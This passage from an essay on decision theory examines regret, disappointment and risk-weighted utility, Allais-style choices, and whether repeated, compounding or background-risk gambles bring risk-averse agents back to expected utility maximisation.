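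Disappointment theories, which the same economists developed a few years later, compare a result with what the agent expected from the chosen option itself. In a simple version, the agent subtracts from each result any shortfall below the option's ordinary expected utility. L2 has an expected utility of 1.09, so $0 is worth −1.09, $1M is worth 0.91 and $5M is worth 2, for a total of 0.999. L1 is certain to pay $1M, so it can't disappoint and scores 1. L3 and L4 score 0.0121 and 0.02, the same as for the example agent, and the two rules give the same score to every gamble with two possible results.

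This agent makes the Allais choices with a penalty for disappointment much smaller than nine times the value of $1M. But most of the disappointment in L2 comes from the 89% chance of winning $1M, which disappoints the agent because L2 was worth slightly more. If the agent were disappointed only by the $0, L2 would score 1.079 and the agent would choose it. People who choose L1 say that they don't want to risk the million, and would be surprised to hear that they are avoiding the disappointment of winning it.

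### Making room for what might have happened

Koch and colleagues also aim to show, more generally, that an agent can care about what would have happened without violating any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They describe an outcome by the option the agent chose and by what every available option would have produced. If an agent's preferences over lotteries on these richer outcomes satisfy the four axioms, it maximises expected utility, and its utility function may depend on all this information.

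On this description, the two choices about $3,000 and $4,000 no longer conflict with independence. When outcomes are sums of money, each lottery in the second pair is a 25% chance of the matching lottery in the first pair and otherwise $0, so the axiom forbids the reversal. When outcomes are described more finely, each option in the second pair is a 1/16 chance of the matching situation in the first pair and a 15/16 chance of something else. The axiom doesn't apply because this other part includes which option the agent chose, and so differs between the two options.

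The drawback of the richer description is that an agent can satisfy the axiom under it and still have circular preferences over plain lotteries. Koch and colleagues give an example with three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. An agent that cares only about doing better than the option it rejected prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, because in each comparison it has a 5/9 chance of coming out ahead. The cycle disappears on the richer description, because having the first lottery instead of the second counts as different from having it instead of the third.

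They also rework earlier results to show that an agent that uses one such utility function for every pair of options can avoid these circles in general only if regret does not influence its choices. Its utility must be the sum of a part that depends on what it gets and a part that is the same whichever option it takes. An agent whose choices are influenced by regret therefore satisfies independence on the richer outcomes, but its preferences between lotteries may violate transitivity, which most critics of independence wanted to keep.

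Satisfying the axioms on the richer outcomes does little to guarantee good choices. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of dying and the other with a 1/7 chance. Suppose they get one unit of utility for surviving the more dangerous game when the safer one would have killed them, half a unit for the reverse, and nothing otherwise. If the two results are independent, the more dangerous game has an expected utility of 5/42 and the safer one 3/42. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could make sense elsewhere, since a judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm that bail does to people who would not have reoffended than to the crimes it prevents. That may be right, but it means we have to decide which utility functions are sensible, because the axioms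 don't determine this.

Koch and colleagues identify the further axiom that separates their theory from the usual one. Roughly, an agent must be indifferent between two situations if it takes the same action in both and has the same chances of each actual result, whatever the other actions would have produced. The dispute about Allais then becomes a dispute about this axiom. A defender of expected utility over money can no longer rely on independence alone and has to argue that it is irrational to care about what would have happened.

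Bradley and Stefánsson reach a similar position by another route in *Counterfactual desirability*. They start from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition is a probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true. They add propositions about what would have happened otherwise, such as "I got nothing, but could have had a million". An agent with the Allais preferences or the mother's preference then maximises desirability, though not expected utility. This agent still takes averages, but the value it places on what happens in one state can depend on what would have happened in another. They show that turning desirability into standard expected utility requires extra conditions, whose implications for belief they find highly implausible.

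### Pettigrew's redescription of Buchak's agents

Pettigrew argues that we can redescribe every agent that follows Buchak's rule as an expected utility maximiser. His outcomes pair each result with the act that led to it. To get a pair's new utility, he multiplies the result's old utility by the result's weight in Buchak's formula and divides by the result's probability. The probabilities cancel when we take the ordinary expectation, so each act keeps the score that Buchak's rule gave it.

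Buchak had considered a similar method in her book and found it inconsistent. If two results of an act are equally good, their separate weights depend on which one we list first, so the method gave them different utilities for no reason. Pettigrew avoids this by merging equally good results before working out their weight, and Buchak accepts that this solves the problem. Her new objection is that the resulting utilities make no sense. The table shows the resulting utilities for the example agent's L2, first using the usual utilities and then using the usual utilities lowered by 1.

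| | $0 | $1M | $5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Weight | 0.0199 | 0.9701 | 0.01 |
| Old utility | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New utility | 0 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| Old utility, lowered by 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility | −1.99 | 0 | 0.10 |

Winning $5M in L2 is worse than winning $1M in L2 with the usual utilities, but better after the change. Because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, both versions describe the same preferences. So if there is a fact about which result the agent would rather have, Pettigrew's new utilities can't measure it.

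A defender could use a different formula. The example agent scores L2 0.0999 below L2's ordinary expected utility, so we could subtract 0.0999 from the utility of each of L2's results as a penalty for having run that risk. The results then keep their order wherever we set the zero of the utility scale. Moving from L1 to L2 adds 0.09 to ordinary expected utility and 0.0999 to the risk penalty, while moving from L3 to L4 adds the same 0.09 to expected utility but only 0.0821 to the penalty.

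This version avoids the objection about order, but not Buchak's broader complaint that a single number for each outcome mixes the old utilities and r, two attitudes that her theorem derives separately from preferences. We still need both to calculate how much risk lowers that number. Schwarz would still prefer to keep the simple rule and restrict the utility function, and he cites Pettigrew's work as an example. He also notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and he allows that they may be right. But if we choose between the two descriptions for convenience, we can't use that choice to show that the agent is irrational under one and rational under the other.

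### Is the value of an act an estimate?

Pettigrew also argues that expected utility is the right way to value acts. He treats the value an agent gives an act as an estimate of the act's actual utility, and measures how far off the estimates are. Buchak illustrates the argument with bets on a fair coin and an agent with r(p) = p².

| Act | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
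|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If we square the error of each estimate and add up the squares, the total is 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 6,250 for the risk-weighted agent, whichever way the coin lands. Pettigrew proves that for every agent that departs from expected utility, some set of estimates produced by taking expectations is closer to the truth in every state.

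Buchak points out that this is not the usual kind of dominance. The risk-weighted agent chooses not to bet, and no other act is better in both states. Nor is its estimate of any one bet worse in both states. For example, its estimate for the bet on heads is more accurate than the expected utility maximiser's if the coin lands tails. The maximiser does better only on total squared error, because squaring penalises one large error more than two moderate ones. If we add up the absolute errors instead, both agents are off by 100 whichever way the coin lands.

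Her main reply is that the agent has no reason to care about this total. An agent that gives more weight to bad results will think it more important to be close to the truth when the truth is bad, so it won't count all errors equally. And since an act's value as a means need not be an estimate of its result, the agent only needs a ranking of its acts. Anyone who insists on a measure that treats all errors alike is already assuming an answer to the question of how to rank acts. She concedes that if her theory is right, we must give up an appealing picture of what deliberation is for, in which an agent is simply trying to estimate the value of its acts accurately.

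### If the agent never finds out

One way to test these redescriptions is to remove the possibility of disappointment. Suppose the lotteries pay into a fund for the agent's grandchildren, the agent dies before the draw, and nobody tells the grandchildren about the choice. Then nobody can be disappointed at losing the million. An agent who chose L1 over L2 only to avoid that disappointment, and who thinks $5M is twice as good for the grandchildren as $1M, should now choose L2.

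Someone who still chooses L1 must have another reason. Bell's formula, as Koch and colleagues use it, allows for this, since it subtracts the same amount for missing $4,000 whether or not anyone finds out. But then it is odd to call this amount regret, and we can no longer simply argue that the outcomes differ because one of them hurts.

Now suppose that the agent lives and learns what it has won, but not which ticket came up. If it wins nothing with L2, it knows that L1 would have paid $1M. If it wins nothing with L4, there is only a 1 in 90 chance that L3 would have paid, so the loss should hurt less. But if the pain is proportional to this chance, the expected pain is the same in both lotteries, because 0.90 × d/90 = 0.01d. The agent will again choose both L1 and L3, or neither. To get L1 and L4, we have to suppose that a 1 in 90 chance of having missed the million hurts less than 1/90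 as much as knowing that it was missed. This builds into the utility function the special weight of certainty that the redescription was meant to explain.

The mother does better in this test. She can toss the coin without her children ever knowing and may still think she treated them fairly, because she owed Tom a chance, not the experience of having one. The example agent can't give a similar reason for treating the $0 in L2 as worse than the $0 in L4, since both leave it with the same amount of money. It must either insist that losing a guarantee makes the result worse even if nobody ever notices, or accept that the two results are equally bad and defend the way it weighs them, as Buchak does.

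## Do many gambles together bring such agents back to expected utility?

Buchak's agents give extra weight to the worst result of a gamble, but almost everyone faces more than one gamble in a lifetime. Gains and losses on many small risks tend to cancel out, so an agent that considers them together has less reason to turn them down than one that considers each by itself. If it considers enough of them together, its choices may be indistinguishable from those of an expected utility maximiser.

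### One bet or a hundred

Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. As Thoma recounts in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the colleague refused but said he would accept a series of 100 such bets. The series pays $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money on it is about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser cannot have both preferences if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever he had won or lost on the first 99 bets, he would refuse the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

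An agent with r(p) = p² that values every dollar equally does have both preferences. It scores a single bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. One bet has a standard deviation of $150. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of independent bets, so for 100 bets it is $1,500, and the total is close to normally distributed. The agent's score for a gamble is the average of the worse of two independent draws, which for a normal distribution is 0.564 standard deviations below the mean. It therefore scores the 100 bets at 5,000 − 846, or about $4,150.

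| Number of bets | Mean | Standard deviation | Score | Score per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | 212 | −12.5 | −6.3 |
| 3 | 150 | 260 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 4,155 | 41.5 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 15,000 | 491,500 | 49.2 |

The table's score for the 100 bets is calculated from the exact probabilities. Thoma reports a slightly lower score, $4,004.56. Either way, the agent accepts any package of three or more bets, and its score per bet approaches the average payoff of $50 as the number of bets grows.

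Suppose the agent can take one bet a day for 100 days. It refuses every bet if it treats each day as a separate problem, but accepts every bet if it chooses one plan for all 100 days. An expected utility maximiser that values every dollar equally makes the same choices however it groups the bets, because the expected utility of the series is the sum of the expected utilities of the bets.

### Armstrong's convergence result

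Armstrong generalised this in 2009, in an argument that *On The Independence Axiom* discusses. Suppose an agent will face n independent gambles whose utilities add up, each with a mean of at least β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. The total then has a mean of at least nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is therefore at most K/(β√n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

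In place of independence, Armstrong assumes that a prospect with very little spread relative to its mean is worth almost as much as receiving its mean for certain, and that no prospect is worth more than its mean. If the number of gambles, n, is large enough, accepting all of them is worth almost their whole combined mean. Refusing gambles that make up more than a small share of that mean would leave the agent with a prospect worth less. The agent must therefore accept nearly everything an expected utility maximiser would accept.

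The agent with r(p) = p² meets both conditions, since the score it gives a gamble never exceeds the gamble's mean and never falls more than 0.58 standard deviations below it. But the result concerns only the agent's behaviour over a long series of gambles, so it does not restore the independence axiom. The agent can still make the Allais choices when those are the only two it faces.

### Choosing for a whole life

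Thoma argues that this convergence undermines Buchak's theory. People are rarely offered 100 bets at once, but they face similar risks repeatedly. In one of her examples, cycling to work always takes the same time, while the train may get her there early enough for coffee or make her late. With stakes matching those of Samuelson's bet, a resolute agent will cycle if it plans two journeys together but take the train if it plans three. It will also take the train if it plans two journeys along with an unrelated choice between a reliable and an unreliable restaurant for lunch.

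We therefore need to know how much of its life the agent should consider at once. Thoma starts from a view she finds in the work of the philosopher James Joyce, that a decision based on a simplified picture of the problem is rational only if the agent can justifiably believe it would decide the same way with everything relevant included. Decision theorists call the complete version the grand-world problem. For a resolute agent that follows Buchak's rule, it includes every other risk the agent will take. In that problem the agent should treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would, so Samuelson's colleague was wrong to refuse the bet. Thoma remarks that he was probably accepting worse gambles every day by keeping some of his retirement savings in shares.

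A defender of Buchak can let agents choose how far ahead to look, or allow them to depart from their plans. An agent with one fixed r may then accept all of the bets, some of them or none. Depending on how each agent groups its choices, one with a very cautious r may accept the bets while one with a bolder r refuses them. Buchak meant r to describe a steady trait, how prudent or venturesome someone is. Thoma objects that with this much freedom r no longer describes such a trait and gives the agent little guidance.

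An agent might habitually look, say, a month ahead, and its r would then predict its choices. Thoma allows for this, but the habit would explain much of the agent's behaviour, and Buchak's theory gives no reason to favour a month over a decade.

The argument seems to depend on resolute choice, which many decision theorists reject. A sophisticated agent knows that it will refuse the hundredth bet, so it treats the ninety-ninth as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. It would pay up to about $4,150 to bind itself to accept them all. Thoma replies that in real life nobody knows which bet will be the last, so this backward reasoning cannot start. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, adds that even when the end is known, a sophisticated agent moves towards expected utility in its early decisions if its later options all carry some risk.

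### Is a sure million ever sure?

An agent's situation is uncertain even if it never takes another bet. Suppose the agent that values every dollar equally has savings whose future value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000. Taking Samuelson's bet then raises its score by about $49.40, whereas the bet alone scored −25. Losing $100 hardly affects how the agent's finances turn out, so r barely reduces the bet's value.

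*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) shows that this applies to more than one rule. For every bounded gamble with a positive average payoff, some level of background risk makes accepting the gamble stochastically dominate refusing it. With plausible background risk, no theory that respects stochastic dominance and takes that risk into account can explain why people often refuse an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11.

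Thoma and the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg make a similar point about Allais's lotteries, which involve much larger sums. A million dollars is valuable for what it leads to, and a life with an extra million can still go badly. So they replace each prize with a normal distribution centred on its usual utility of 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the scores for r(p) = p² when each distribution has a standard deviation of 0.2.

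| Lottery | Score with fixed prizes | Score with uncertain prizes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| L2 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| L3 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| L4 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

The example agent now chooses L2 and L4, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. It makes the Allais choices only if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. A slightly more cautious agent still makes them at 0.1, but it would have to be practically certain that its life will go better with the million than without it.

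In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) first disputes the numbers. She thinks few people value $5M twice as much as $1M, and suggests a ratio nearer 1.3. She also thinks the distributions should be lopsided. A million dollars makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so a life with it will probably go very well, with only a small chance of going badly. A life without it will probably be fine, with a small chance of being wonderful. With these changes, an agent with r(p) = p² makes the Allais choices even when the spread is as high as 0.17. Buchak admits that both sides are speculating, because nobody knows how people who make these choices picture life with a million dollars.

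Her other reply is that people must accept the terms of a thought experiment. Someone who proposes to jump onto the track in a trolley problem has not accepted them, and neither has someone who wonders whether the million will make them miserable. If people take the sums as final prizes, their reasoning is sound and her theory captures it. If they should have thought about the rest of their lives, they have misapplied a sound form of reasoning. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, and it is enough to show that expected utility theory leaves something out. But it makes her theory less useful as a guide, since on this view real choices about money seldom have the structure that justifies choosing L1.

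### Risks that do not average out

The convergence results require gambles that are largely independent. If a single coin decides all 100 of Samuelson's bets, the agent will win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and it scores the package at −$2,500, exactly 100 times its score for one bet. If instead every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.1 and the total is roughly normally distributed, the score per bet never rises above about $23, however many bets there are. If the correlation is above about 0.35, the agent refuses any number of them. A portfolio of shares that all fall in the same crash is more like these correlated bets than like independent ones.

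Convergence can also be very slow. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people, which cures slightly more people on average. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the number cured still prefers the sure cures when it faces the choice 2,540 times. Wilkinson says that an agent with r(p) = p² needs just 11 repetitions to prefer the gambles, but this agent values 11 gambles at only about 1.1 and 11 sure cures at 11. The correct number is about 320,000, because the gambles' advantage in the average grows by 0.01 with each repetition, while the deduction for their spread is about 5.7 times the square root of the number of repetitions.

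This correction supports Wilkinson's claim that risk aversion survives in practice. A moderately cautious agent can keep preferring the sure cures all its life. If two options have the same average, an agent that dislikes risk will prefer the safer one however often it faces the choice.

A single large risk is another exception. Suppose the agent still values every dollar equally and is offered an even chance of winning $2M or losing $1M. It would accept only if its other risks added up to about 35 million of Samuelson's bets. Wilkinson mentions a political leader deciding whether to start a war, and argues that the right theory matters most in such cases. A theory's agreement with its rivals in most everyday decisions is no reason to reject it, and nobody would reject utilitarianism on that ground.

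He is less convincing when he suggests that people could keep their ordinary caution by having a more extreme r. To refuse the package of 100 bets, an agent with r(p) = pᵏ would need a k of more than 1,000. That agent would not risk $100 on a single coin toss even to win all the money in the world. Buchak's theory can therefore defend caution about rare, large or correlated risks, and about long shots that are only slightly favourable, but it can't defend refusing small favourable bets, which is what made it attractive to people like Samuelson's colleague.

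### Wealth that compounds

So far the payoffs have added up. When each bet instead multiplies the agent's wealth, the average result can be a poor guide to what the agent will probably end up with, even over a long series. Suppose a fair coin raises the agent's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but a win followed by a loss leaves the agent with only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had. If it starts with $100, its median wealth after 100 rounds is 52 cents, while a few enormous fortunes bring the average to about $13,000.

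*On The Independence Axiom* therefore objects that Armstrong's result excludes the cases that matter most. The objection is correct for the agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in wealth. The worse of two results is never more than their geometric mean. For two independent series of these bets, the average of that geometric mean falls slightly with every round, so the agent values the series below its starting wealth and refuses it, however many rounds we offer. An expected utility maximiser with the same utility function accepts.

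The agent does not maximise growth either. If a win raises wealth by 60% instead of 50%, a typical player still loses about 2% a round, but the agent accepts a long enough series. Over many identical rounds, its score grows at the same rate as that of an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of wealth. Repetition therefore brings the agent close to maximising expected utility, but with a different utility function from its own.

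The growth rule goes back to John Kelly, who in 1956 calculated how fast a gambler's wealth grows over time. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) reports that Kelly considered utility unnecessary for the problems he was studying. His rule is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes. In the example where a win adds 50% to the stake and a loss takes 40% of it, the gambler should stake a quarter of their wealth each time. A win then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so typical wealth grows by about 0.6% a round.

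The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have extended this idea into a programme they call ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average over all possible results. Wealth that compounds is not ergodic, as the example shows. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) proposes that agents should maximise the long-run growth rate of their own wealth. They do this by finding a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic and maximising its expected rate of change. The transformation is the logarithm if gains and losses compound, and wealth itself if they add up, in which case the agent maximises its average gain.

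### Does maximising growth violate independence?

*On The Independence Axiom* claims that such an agent violates the axiom because its utility function depends on how its wealth changes over time, but can't be exploited because it keeps to a plan for the whole series of gambles. The first claim is false while the dynamics stay the same. With compounding, the agent maximises expected log wealth, so it satisfies independence. The usual money pumps fail because the agent obeys the axiom, not because it keeps to a plan. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also interprets ergodicity economics as maximising the geometric growth rate, and criticises it for never defining the problem it is meant to solve.

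The post makes a related mistake about Ellsberg's urn. It gives the growth rate from staking a fraction f of one's wealth as p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), and argues that because this is concave in p, uncertainty about p lowers average growth. But for a fixed stake the formula is linear in p, so the average growth rate over all possible urns equals the growth rate at the average probability, and the agent has no reason to avoid the unknown urn. The post adds, correctly, that an agent that knows p can choose a better stake, but this shows only that information is valuable, as it is for any expected utility maximiser.

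The case for a violation is stronger when the dynamics vary. Suppose an agent with $100 can toss a coin and end up with $200 or $50. If it treats this as a compounding bet, it is indifferent. If it treats it as a gain of $100 or a loss of $50, it will pay up to $25 to play. This makes sense if different opportunities follow the two bets, for example if the agent can reinvest its wealth after one but not the other. But then $50 isn't the same final outcome in both, and the agent doesn't violate the axiom. If nothing follows either bet, the agent is ranking the same prospect in two ways. Someone could sell it the toss for $20 as an additive bet, then describe the toss as a compounding bet, and the agent would give it back for nothing.

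The rule may also fail to rank options that make wealth grow in different ways. Someone with $50,000 might have to choose between a job that adds $5,000 to their wealth each year and a fund that grows by 5% a year. One growth rate is in dollars and the other in per cent. The fund leaves them richer only after about 27 years, so they must decide when they will need the money. If the results are also uncertain, they need a way to value wealth at that date, and a utility function provides this.

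Maximising growth does depart from the axiom in one kind of case, where the date of a payment is uncertain. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) finds that no transformation makes the growth rate ergodic in such gambles, so maximising growth is no longer equivalent to maximising expected utility. An example with additive payments shows how independence can fail. An agent takes one job after another. Job A pays $100 after two years, or $50 a year, and job B pays $30 after six months, or $60 a year, so the agent prefers B. Now suppose that each time it looks for work, there is an even chance that it must spend a year without pay instead. With A, it earns an average of $50 per round and the average round lasts a year and a half, so it makes about $33 a year. With B, it earns an average of $15 per round and the average round lasts nine months, so it makes $20 a year. It now prefers A,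 although both options have been mixed with the same third one.

Nobody can exploit this reversal. When offered the choice between A and B, the agent still wants A, because finishing sooner would only bring the next risk of an unpaid year sooner. Samuelson's argument about exclusive branches doesn't apply, because over its career the agent goes through both branches, one after the other. The violation disappears once we treat the agent's whole career as the outcome, since it then prefers the career with the higher average income.
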